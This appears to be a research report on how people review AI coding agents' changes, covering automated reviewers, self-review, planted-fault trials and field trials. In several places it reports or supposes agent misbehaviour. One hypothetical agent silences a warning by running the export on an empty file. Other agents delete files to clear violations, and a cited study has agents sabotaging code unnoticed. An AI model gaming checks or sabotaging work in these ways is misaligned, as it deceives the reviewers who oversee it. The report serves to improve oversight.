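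The reviewer should also recheck more than the corrected lines, because repairs sometimes broke other features. Across the ten agents, the share of chains in which a working test broke at some point was 3 to 9 percentage points higher when the agents could try to repair each failure.

### A 900-line change

Suppose an agent adds partial refunds to the shop, so that a customer can return one item from an order. The pull request has 900 lines and the reviewer has an hour. If she reads five lines a minute, she would need three hours to read everything, so she divides up the pull request.

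| Part | Lines | What she does | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refund amount and payment request | 110 | Reads it | The code refunds the full price of an item that the customer bought at a discount |
| Database change | 40 | Reads it | The change overwrites the status of old refunds |
| Rules on who may issue refunds | 30 | Reads them | The page hides the button from junior staff, but the server still accepts their requests |
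| The same edit in 40 places | 240 | Samples eight places | One place needed a different edit |
| New tests | 230 | Samples the inputs and expected results | The agent copied the expected results from the program's own output |
| Refund form | 130 | Tries it once in a browser | The form fails on an unusual order |
| Generated list of library versions | 120 | Leaves it to tests and a security scan | A new library works but sends customer data elsewhere |

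The first three parts total 180 lines and take 36 minutes to review. The eight sampled places total about 48 lines and take another ten minutes, which leaves 14 minutes for the tests and the form.

Sampling works well for catching a mistake that the agent repeated. If ten of the 40 edits are wrong, a random sample of eight has a 92% chance of including at least one of them. If only one is wrong, the chance is 20%. The reviewer could do better by having software list any edits that differ from the usual pattern and reading those instead. That would not help if one place needed a different edit but got the same one as the rest.

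A reviewer can still miss a mistake after reading every line of a critical part. The refund calculation looks correct to anyone who doesn't know that the shop offers discounts, and the tests pass because every order in them is at full price. If the session log shows that the agent never opened the code that handles discounts, the reviewer could ask whether the calculation accounts for them before approving the change.

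The database change is the hardest part to undo, so a sensible reviewer might ask the agent to submit it separately. Nearly half (47%) of Newman and colleagues' respondents found pull requests too large at least half the time, but only 18% had used, or seen others use, a rule that blocks oversized ones. When a change is split, however, a fault that arises from two parts working together may not be visible in either pull request.

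### Automated reviewers

An automated reviewer is a model that reads a pull request and comments on it. Cloudflare, which runs internet infrastructure, first gave a model the diff and asked it to find bugs. Cloudflare's own account, Skidmore's *大規模なAIコードレビューのオーケストレーション*, reports that the model made vague suggestions, invented syntax errors and recommended error handling for functions that already had it.

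The company now runs up to seven reviewing agents on each change, with each agent covering one concern such as security, performance or documentation. Another agent removes duplicate findings, judges how serious the rest are and posts a single comment. The system can approve clean code and block a merge if it finds a serious problem. Skidmore calls its bug reports impressively accurate, but this is the company's own assessment.

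Independent assessments are less favorable, although some tested older models. *Studying Quality Improvements Recommended via Manual and Automated Code Review* (2026) assessed 269 ChatGPT comments that raised points human reviewers had not. It rated 43% as meaningful, 25% as not meaningful, and 32% as generic, such as requests to double-check the change. In one mistaken comment, ChatGPT warned that two log messages might duplicate each other, although they were in separate branches of the code and could never both appear. In *Automated Code Review Using Large Language Models at Ericsson* (2025), developers at the company rated AI reviews of ten code snippets and also found some irrelevant or completely wrong.

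Vendors tend to report how often developers act on comments. *State of AI Code Review 2026* (2026), by the review vendor Kodus, used the company's own data and found that 33% of 180,739 suggestions were incorporated into code. The monthly rate rose from 25% to 48% over eight months. The suggestions may have improved, but developers may also have started letting agents apply them automatically, which would raise the rate without anyone judging the suggestions useful.

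Even a fixed rate of action on comments is a poor measure of their accuracy. Developers ignore some correct comments as trivial and follow some wrong ones. One of Newman and colleagues' interviewees had seen people introduce problems into working code because of a comment that sounded plausible but made no sense. *Large Language Models (LLMs) for Source Code Analysis* (2025) describes a study at Mozilla and Ubisoft in which AI comments prompted revisions as often as people's comments did, but that result covers only the AI comments that reviewers had accepted.

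The best evidence on how these comments affect reviewers comes from a controlled experiment in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues, 2024), in which 29 developers carried out 72 reviews of small Python and Java programs with planted problems. Some reviews started from scratch, some from a review by ChatGPT, and others from a complete list of the planted problems, which the researchers passed off as machine-generated.

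Reviewers kept 89% of the issues that ChatGPT had raised. They reported more minor problems than people working without help, but no more serious ones. They also concentrated on the places that the comments pointed to, whereas people without comments varied widely in where they found problems. This is good evidence that comments draw attention away from the rest of the code, so people may be less likely to notice a serious fault that the automated reviewer misses.

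Tufano and colleagues used GPT-4, and a current model would probably write better comments. That alone may not save reviewers time or keep them from focusing on the commented places. Reviewers given a complete list still focused on those places, and they saved no time because they had to understand each comment and check it against the code. The programs had at most 528 lines, though, and a complete list might save time on a larger change.

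The developers Newman and colleagues surveyed had a more favourable impression. Of these, 68% said AI had made their reviews faster, and 78% said it had made them better. People can misjudge their own speed, but these developers were also using newer models on code they knew. However, 54% said AI comments missed important issues at least half the time, and 46% said they worried at least half the time that their own review was insufficient after relying on AI.

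Developers who used AI for review reported slightly more difficulty keeping up with the volume of pull requests than those who didn't, probably because developers with long queues are more likely to try the tools.

In everyday use, it is less clear whether people cut back on reviewing once a bot is introduced. *Automated Code Review In Practice* (2024) found that the average number of human comments fell from 0.31 to 0.28 after a company introduced a review bot, a change that was not statistically significant. The count doesn't show where people looked, and it was so low to begin with that it could reveal little about whether they reviewed less.

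A reviewer could limit how much the automated comments direct her attention by reading the critical parts of the change before opening them. Developers may not like this order. In a trial at the Swedish company WirelessCar, *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance* (2025) found that developers generally preferred getting the AI's review at the start to asking for help when they wanted it, though this depended on how well they knew the code and how serious the change was. Reviewers in Tufano and colleagues' experiment also got the AI's review at the start, and it strongly directed their attention.

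### Agents that review their own code

In the LeadDev survey, 47% of respondents said their organisations rely on AI coding agents to review the code those agents wrote. Kerner doesn't make clear whether this means the same session, a new session with the same model, or just the same product. In the same survey, 82% said developers still manually review most or all AI-generated code before merging it. If both percentages refer to the same respondents, at least 29% gave both answers.

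However, people often read changes only partially. Only 26% of survey respondents were very confident that they understood AI-generated changes as thoroughly as human-written ones. In answer to another question, 58% said they understood the intent of the code but not every detail, and 11% said they mostly checked that it ran and passed its tests. CodeRabbit sells a separate reviewer, so it benefits if self-review looks risky, but the concern is reasonable.

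An agent might be too generous to code it recognises as its own. *Self-Attribution Bias* (2026) had models rate fixes for real bugs from 0 to 10, and they rated their own fixes as more correct than identical fixes attributed to other models. In *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026), three agents scored 117 research papers written by agents. Favouritism affected the scores less than how strict each reviewer was overall. One reviewer gave every author the lowest scores of the three, and another gave every author the highest.

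Hiding the author's name would remove favouritism, but it wouldn't help if the reviewer and the author lack the same knowledge. The agent in the export example assumed that an order's timestamp holds only a date. A new session with the same model has the same training, so it may well make the same assumption when it reads the diff and approve the fix.

*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) compared reviews of 30 samples of Claude Opus 4.6's work (code, tutorials and presentation scripts), which contained 150 planted errors in total. Two reviews by Opus 4.6, each in a new session, found 42.7% of the errors. One Opus review and one by a different model found 56.7%. The mixed pair also overlapped less, with both reviews finding 41.2% of the errors that at least one found, compared with 52.2% for the two Opus reviews.

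This suggests that different models miss partly different errors. But two reviews by GPT-5.4 did not do significantly worse than the mixed pair, so the second model may have helped because it was a better reviewer, not because it was different. On code alone, the author's own model in a new session had the highest accuracy. Song could not fully verify the records of the same-model reviews, and excluded one run because its findings appeared word for word in the script that saved them. The most important limitation is that the errors were planted, so the experiment can't show whether a model overlooks its own mistakes.

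*Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (2026) tested reviews of real drafts. Codex GPT-5.5 solved 71.6% of the study's programming problems alone, 84.5% when it reviewed its own drafts, and 89.7% when Claude Opus 4.7 reviewed them. Self-review achieved about 70% of the gain from Claude's review, so Codex could correct many of its own mistakes. When Claude wrote the drafts, no reviewer improved on them. Helpful reviews mostly fixed a small flaw, while harmful ones replaced a working draft with one that failed. The problems were self-contained, whereas a reviewer of the export fix would need to know how the shop stores its orders.

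In a harder test, Cuadron and Gupta had ten models each judge 2,180 pieces of code without knowing which model had written them. Half were faulty submissions from the chains of requests, each matched with a correct one that the same model had produced in another attempt. The reviewers were right 53% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Seven of them accepted 77 to 95% of the faulty code, and the other three rejected 41 to 58% of the correct code.

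Every reviewer's catch rate exceeded its false alarm rate by at most 15 percentage points. If 5% of changes were faulty, and a reviewer caught 65% of those but also rejected 50% of the sound ones, only 6% of the changes it rejected would be faulty, compared with 5% if it rejected changes at random.

All the faulty submissions had already satisfied the agent that wrote them, so they probably contained few obvious mistakes. Automated reviewers may therefore do better on ordinary pull requests. But the reviewers struggled with code from all ten models, so assigning the review to a different model is not enough to catch such faults.

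Asking the reviewing model a more specific question may help more than switching models. Vagabond Research's *The Bug That Shipped*, an informal test by a blogger, had five models write code for ten situations that often cause failures, and then review it. They caught the critical fault 13% of the time. In one case, the code retried a failed request after waiting one second, then two, then four. If a service goes down, thousands of programs running this code can retry at the same moments and overload it again. The models usually approved the code. But when the blogger asked what would happen if 1,000 clients used it at once, they all explained the problem and suggested adding random delays.

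That question nearly gives away the answer, so the test doesn't show that the models would have found the fault without it. It does suggest that a reviewer can get more from a model by asking about a concrete case than by asking whether the code is correct. For the export fix, she could ask what happens to an order placed at 14:05 on the 31st, but she would think to ask that only if she already suspected that the time of day mattered.

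## Testing whether reviewers catch more

Displays, flags and automated comments are useful if they help a reviewer suspect the right cause. For example, a reviewer who suspects that the time of day matters can find the export bug in a minute. To test whether these tools help, researchers give people work with known faults and count how many they catch. They can't do this with a team's ordinary work because nobody has a complete list of its faults.

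### How to run a planted-fault trial

A team could test a tool that lists an agent's assumptions beside each diff by taking 40 finished changes and preparing two versions of each, one sound and one with a single fault. For example, the sound version of a fix to an order export keeps every order before the start of 1 April, while the faulty version keeps orders only up to the start of 31 March. Both versions pass their tests. Each reviewer sees only one version of a change, and the team randomly chooses which version to show and whether to include the list of assumptions.

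For each review, the team records whether the reviewer accepted the change, how long she took and how confident she was. It calculates the catch rate from the faulty versions and the false alarm rate from the sound ones. Without sound versions, a reviewer who rejected everything would get a perfect score. The confidence ratings may show which verdicts need a second look.

Both groups should have the same conditions apart from the display, and ideally neither should know that the other exists, as in Chou and colleagues' test of a project map. People who know they have the plain version may expect to do worse and try less hard. In *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, some participants saw an AI label on passages that others saw without one. People had written all the code before October 2021, so real differences between human and AI code could not explain the result.

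The team should also decide in advance what counts as catching a fault. A reviewer who rejects the export fix because she dislikes a variable name has not caught a fault. In *Fixed or Deleted?* (2026), which tests agents' repairs rather than people's reviews, the researchers wrote both the defects and the scoring rules before they ran any agent.

The share of faulty changes is harder to choose, because people miss more of what they rarely see. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) measured this effect in people who labelled images. As the share of targets rose, they missed fewer targets and raised more false alarms. In one experiment, individuals missed more than half of the targets when 10% of the images contained one. A trial in which half the changes are faulty will therefore probably overstate how many faults the same people would catch at work.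 It can still compare two displays fairly if both groups see the same share of faulty changes.

*What Will Replace Pull Requests?* (2026) announces a trial that should help settle whether people who review a finished change benefit from the session record. Developers will review agents' changes with either the diff alone or the diff plus one addition: the original prompt, a short rationale, or the full session record. The researchers plan to measure defects found, false positives, correct decisions and time.

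### Why satisfaction, speed and comment counts are not enough

People can like a display and feel surer of their verdicts without judging any better. In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026) gave 86 Python programmers short functions, each with an assertion, and asked whether the assertion was correct. An assertion is a line of code that states what must be true of the function's result. Some programmers also saw a plain-language explanation of the assertion, which the researchers had predicted would help.

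The explanations did not help overall. People were significantly less accurate when an explanation left out one of the assertion's conditions than when it was complete. The incomplete explanations also made people more confident than no explanation did (4.25 versus 3.99 on a scale that ends at 5). A vendor that judged the explanations by these programmers' confidence would have counted the worst ones as an improvement.

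Review speed can be just as misleading. Programmers who wrongly accepted an incorrect assertion took 97 seconds on average, while those who correctly rejected one took 123. A tool that encouraged people to accept plausible work would therefore make reviews faster. People given complete explanations took the longest, but they were no more accurate than people given none.

In a count of comments, a remark about spacing carries the same weight as one about a lost payment. In the experiment by Tufano and colleagues, such a count would have shown a benefit even though the number of serious problems found did not rise. *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests* (2026) warns that the volume and speed of comments do not show whether a review improves the code, and recommends linking comments to later commits, test results and reverts.

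### What 36 programmers missed

*Looks Fine to Me*, by Dinithi Dissanayake and colleagues in Singapore and at the MIT Media Lab, is the most detailed planted-fault study of people working with a coding agent. It measures how well people check an agent's work without a review tool, which is the baseline any tool has to beat.

The 36 participants were 19 to 35 years old and knew at least basic Python. Each used an agent to write six short functions for a fitness-class business. The agent's code was correct in two tasks. In two others it had a silent defect that passed the supplied checks, and in the remaining two it had a visible failure, where the checks failed and a comment named the problem. The order of these conditions varied between participants. Participants could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples and question the agent. They had to get the code to pass the supplied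 checks before handing it over, but were warned in the instructions that these checks covered only basic functionality.

The researchers recorded every message, edit and test, along with time, confidence and how thoroughly participants felt they had checked. Participants also wore smart glasses that tracked their gaze and a watch that recorded heart activity and breathing.

Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects with a usable outcome, or 39%. The rate varied enormously between tasks.

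| Task | Silent defect | Fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Merge overlapping class times | Also merges classes that run back to back | 1 of 12 |
| List who attended each class | Drops people from their second class | 3 of 12 |
| Show each machine's current status | Uses the first reading instead of the latest | 4 of 12 |
| Order a waiting list | Uses the first request listed instead of the earliest | 5 of 11 |
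| Merge duplicate class tags | Treats "HIIT" and "hiit" as different in the last step | 6 of 12 |
| Add up members' charges | Ignores refunds instead of subtracting them | 9 of 12 |

The defect people missed most often is also the one most similar to the export bug. The agent wrote "less than or equal to" where it needed "less than", so the code failed only at an exact boundary. People spent an average of nearly nine minutes on this task, longer than on most others, and rated their confidence at 4.08 out of 5.

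The paper gives no detection rate for visible failures and reports only that participants readily identified them. A rate would mean little, since nobody could hand over code while the checks were failing. The study also has no false alarm rate for the correct code, so we can't tell whether the people who found more defects were better judges or just more suspicious of everything.

Participants' confidence ratings were almost useless for spotting missed defects. In 34 of the 43 cases where a silent defect remained (79%), the participant rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5, so rechecking only the solutions that participants doubted would have missed most of these defects. Average confidence was only slightly lower for missed defects than for fixed ones, both in the first half of the session (4.12 versus 4.30) and in the second (3.94 versus 4.22).

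Asking people how thoroughly they had checked was more informative. The sixteen participants who fixed one silent defect and missed the other rated themselves 0.93 points more thorough, out of 5, on the task where they succeeded. But they gave these ratings afterwards, and finding a defect may itself make someone feel thorough. People also spent longer on tasks where they fixed the defect (10.8 minutes) than on tasks where they missed it (5.8 minutes), but the longer figure includes the time they needed to repair and retest the code.

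Few participants had simply skipped checking. The 43 failures break down as follows.

| Where checking stopped | Cases |
|---|---|
| Ran only the required checks | 6 |
| Added a general check, such as rerunning the supplied example | 23 |
| Tested a plausible risk that had nothing to do with the defect | 5 |
| Produced a result that exposed the defect but did not recognise it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect but did not fix it | 4 |

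In two-thirds of the failures, the participant never tested anything specific to the task. For instance, rerunning the charges example or asking the agent to "check" its code would not necessarily reveal the ignored refund. Testing a charge followed by an equal refund would, because the total should be zero. A rule like Soei's, which requires only some check after the last edit, could have labelled all of this work verified. A tool that listed untested requirements might have helped with the failures in the first three rows of the table, but it would have done little for the five people who already had the evidence on their screens.

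After participants saw how their solutions to the first three tasks had done, the share of silent defects they fixed rose from 28% to 51%. The improvement remained significant after the researchers adjusted for task difficulty. More of the participants' checks fitted the task, though they did not check more often. One participant said that the results had made them suspect a trap. Someone reviewing a colleague's pull request has no such warning, so 28% is probably the better guide to everyday work. Even that may be too high, because two-thirds of the agent's solutions in the study were faulty.

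Python beginners fixed 17% of silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced ones 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. Visible failures may have made people more alert for a short time. They fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct solution came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, and Dissanayake and colleagues call the finding suggestive.

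Sensor data on gaze and heart activity added little, since neither reliably separated people who found a defect from those who missed it. Typing did separate them. Unexpectedly, people who fixed the defect spent more of the task not typing (62%, compared with 43% for those who missed it), perhaps because they were reading or thinking. A company that judged its reviewers by their activity could easily rank them in the wrong order.

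The study used small functions, whereas a real pull request can span dozens of files. At least one participant put in less effort because the tasks seemed to have low stakes. The agent also made no attempt in its messages to hide the defects. *Coding With "Enemy"*, a study of more than 100 developers presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, found that most of them did not notice when an agent sabotaged their software.

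### Judging better or rejecting more

Suppose one reviewer catches 60% of faulty changes and wrongly rejects 10% of sound ones, while another catches 75% and wrongly rejects 22%. The second might catch more faults only because she is more willing to reject any change.

Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study decisions under uncertainty, separates the two explanations. *Beyond pass or fail* (2026), for instance, uses it to study how well people tell human writing from AI writing. *Discrimination*, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime", measures how well someone tells faulty work from sound work:

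d′ = z(catch rate) − z(false alarm rate)

The function z converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve. It is 0 for 50%, positive for higher percentages and negative for lower ones. Someone who rejects faulty and sound work equally often has a d′ of 0. For the two reviewers,

d′ = z(60%) − z(10%) = 0.25 − (−1.28) = 1.53

d′ = z(75%) − z(22%) = 0.67 − (−0.77) = 1.45 (before rounding the terms)

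The second reviewer is no better than the first at telling faulty changes from sound ones, and is very slightly worse on these figures. If the first reviewer became strict enough to reject 22% of sound changes, the formula predicts that she would catch about 78% of faulty ones. The formula assumes, as a convenient approximation, that the evidence for a fault follows a bell curve of the same width for sound and faulty changes.

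A team may still prefer the second reviewer. In 1,000 changes, 50 of them faulty, she would catch seven or eight more faults and wrongly reject 114 more sound changes, about 15 for each extra fault. That could be a good trade-off for changes to payment code and a poor one for the wording of a help page. But a team that wants this trade-off can get it without a new tool by asking its reviewers to be stricter.

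The experiment with assertions shows that a higher catch rate doesn't necessarily mean better judgment. Overall, programmers rejected 49.0% of the incorrect assertions and 26.1% of the correct ones, which gives a d′ of about 0.62. For one function, they rejected 10% of the incorrect assertions and 8% of the correct ones. For another, they rejected 82% of both. In both cases d′ is close to zero, so people could hardly tell correct assertions from incorrect ones for either function, even though their catch rates were very different. Only a dozen or so people judged each version, so the exact values are unreliable.

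Small studies are also more likely to produce scores of 0% or 100%, where z is infinite. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026) uses a common remedy, which adds 0.5 to each count and 1 to each total. A reviewer who catches all of four faults then scores 4.5 out of 5, or 90%, and if she raises no false alarms on four sound changes, her false-alarm rate is 0.5 out of 5, or 10%. Her d′ is 2.56. With the same perfect record on 40 changes of each kind, it would be 4.50. A very high or low d′ from a handful of verdicts therefore depends more on the number of verdicts than on the reviewer.

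### How many verdicts a trial needs

Suppose that people catch 50% of faults with the ordinary display and that a new one would raise this to 65%. A trial should be large enough to have a good chance of detecting such a gain. By convention, researchers aim for 80% *power*, an 80% chance of a statistically significant result if the effect is real. With the usual 5% threshold for significance, each group needs about

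n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.50 × 0.50 + 0.65 × 0.35) / (0.65 − 0.50)² = 166

verdicts on faulty changes. A slightly more exact formula gives 170.

Only verdicts on faulty changes count towards this number. If half the changes are faulty, each group must review 340, and at ten minutes each the trial takes 113 hours of reviewing. If only 10% are faulty, which would be more realistic, each group must review 1,700 and the trial takes 567 hours. This is a good reason for researchers to plant more faults than reviewers meet at work, even though doing so affects how alert the reviewers are.

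The formula also assumes that the verdicts are independent, meaning that one tells you nothing about another. Verdicts from the same person are not. Someone who knows how shops store timestamps will tend to catch every fault of that kind, and a lenient reviewer will tend to miss faults throughout. The tenth verdict from one person therefore adds less information than the first verdict from someone new. If each person judges m faulty changes, and r is the correlation between two verdicts by the same person, the number of verdicts has to grow by a factor of

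1 + (m − 1) × r

With five faulty changes per person and an assumed correlation of 0.2, the number of verdicts needed rises by a factor of 1.8. Each group then needs 306 verdicts from about 61 people, or 122 people across both groups. If the verdicts were independent, 34 people per group would be enough.

Researchers need fewer participants if everyone uses both displays, because each person's ability then affects both results equally. However, what people learn with the first display can carry over to the second. The improvement that Dissanayake and colleagues saw within one session shows how large this learning can be, so half the participants should start with each display.

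Most studies of displays for agents' work have had between 12 and 36 participants, too few to detect a moderate gain. In the last of Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' studies of a web agent, 12 people judged 24 wrong answers with each interface. Even if all those verdicts had been independent, the study would have had 80% power only for a rise in the catch rate from 50% to about 85%. A group of 36 people who each judged two faulty changes, half of them with a new display, would give the same power to detect a rise from 50% to about 80%. When a study of this size finds no significant difference in catch rates, the display may be useless or well worth having. When it does find one, the true effect is probably smaller than the estimate, because only a very large observed difference is significant in a small sample.

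A trial also needs many different faults, because some are much easier to fix than others. People fixed the refund error in 75% of cases and the merging of back-to-back classes in 8%, so the result of testing a display on only those two would have depended heavily on them. Kaufman and colleagues used 26 functions, each with a correct and an incorrect assertion, and fitted a statistical model that accounted for differences between people and between items. They limited each person to ten items because attention had begun to fall after ten in a pilot. This suggests that a trial of longer reviews would do better to recruit more people than to ask each person for more verdicts.

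### Trials on real pull requests

A planted-fault trial shows what reviewers can do when they are being watched. To learn whether a tool helps in ordinary work, a company can run a *field trial*, in which software randomly decides for each new pull request whether the reviewer sees the tool's signal. The company then follows both groups of pull requests for several months and compares their *escaped defects* (faults that got through review and surfaced later), reverts, and the hours reviewers spend reading.

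Counting escaped defects means tracing each later fix back to the change that introduced the bug. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) did this with the histories of open-source projects and one large company. The best automated reviewer it tested caught 80% of the bugs that people had found before merging, but only 64% of those they found afterwards. This suggests that bugs people miss are also harder for software to catch, so a company shouldn't judge a tool only by the bugs its reviewers already catch.

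A cruder measure counts how often a bug fix follows soon after a change. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* found that within seven days of an AI-authored pull request, the same developer opened a bug fix in the same project 5.3 percentage points more often than after other pull requests. But new features, which faulty code should not cause, also followed 4.8 points more often, because the developers were busier. Any field trial that counts fixes should also count something that faulty code should not cause, such as new features.

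Escaped defects are also rare, so a trial has to be large. If 4% of pull requests had an escaped defect and a tool cut this to 3%, a trial would need about 5,300 pull requests in each group for 80% power. A large company could reach that number within weeks, but a small one would need years.

Two published field trials of AI in code review measured time but not defects. In *DeputyDev*, Khare, Saini and colleagues (2025) tested an automated reviewer at TATA 1mg, an Indian healthcare company that also sells the tool. For a month in 2024, they divided pull requests into three groups of about 240. The tool reviewed one group, and the other two served as controls. Reviews took an average of 198 hours with the tool, compared with 240 and 278 hours in the control groups.

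Using two controls was a good idea because it shows how much the average varies without any tool. The controls' averages differed by 39 hours, and the average with the tool was only 42 hours shorter than that of the faster control. A few pull requests that stayed open for weeks probably dominate these averages. The medians are more convincing, at about 46 and 47 minutes for the controls and 25 minutes with the tool. But the times may be shorter because pull request authors fixed problems before a colleague looked, or because the colleague read less carefully after a tool had commented. Khare and colleagues did not count defects, so they cannot tell which explanation is right. They also excluded the largest quarter of pull requests, which are the hardest to review.

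The other trials took place at Meta, with a tool that writes a patch in response to a reviewer's comment. Maddila, Ghorbani and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale*, randomised whether the patches appeared. In the first trial, changes spent 5.5% longer in review. The time people spent looking at the changes also rose, by 6.7% according to the paper's table of results and 5.5% according to its text. The tool was supposed to save code authors work, but reviewers had started checking the patches. In a second trial, the tool showed patches to authors but collapsed them for reviewers, and the slowdown disappeared.

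The company learned from the first trial that reviewers spent extra time reading the patches, which its offline tests of the model could not have shown. Maddila and colleagues treated this time purely as a drawback. But if some of those reviewers had caught bad patches, collapsing the patches would also have made such catches less likely, and a trial that measures only time can't measure that loss.

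Field trials have problems that laboratory studies avoid. If the software assigns individual pull requests to be reviewed with or without the signal, the same reviewer handles both kinds. If she learns from the signal to ask about timestamps, she will also ask about them in pull requests without it, and the trial will underestimate the tool's effect. If she instead starts to assume that code without a warning is fine, she will miss more faults in the control group, and the trial will overestimate the effect. Assigning whole teams avoids both problems, but a company with 20 teams then has only 20 units to compare.

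Teams also adapt to what a tool measures. If it flags changes above a certain size, developers can split a risky change into smaller ones that it won't flag. *ARCTIC*, a review system described in *From Code Review to Code Critique* (2026), shows developers signals about their own changes, and the researchers planned to compare 247 pairs of consecutive versions to see whether developers respond to one of these signals. A developer who responds may have improved the code or only made the signal go away. The company introduced the system to volunteers, and only some changes were eligible, so a low defect rate among them could reflect careful developers and easy changes. The researchers therefore report adoption and make no causal claims.

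Agents can adapt faster than people, especially if they see the signal while they work. An agent told to clear all warnings could respond to "Export program: not run" by running the export on an empty file. The warning would vanish, but the orders of 31 March would still be missing. Deleting a file also removes the violation in it, so *Fixed or Deleted?* counted a repair only if the files that the pull request had added still existed and contained code.

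A tool that worked in its first month may stop working later. To detect this, a company can permanently hide the tool's signal on a small random share of pull requests. Experts can then review a sample from both groups in depth, without knowing which pull requests had the signal hidden.
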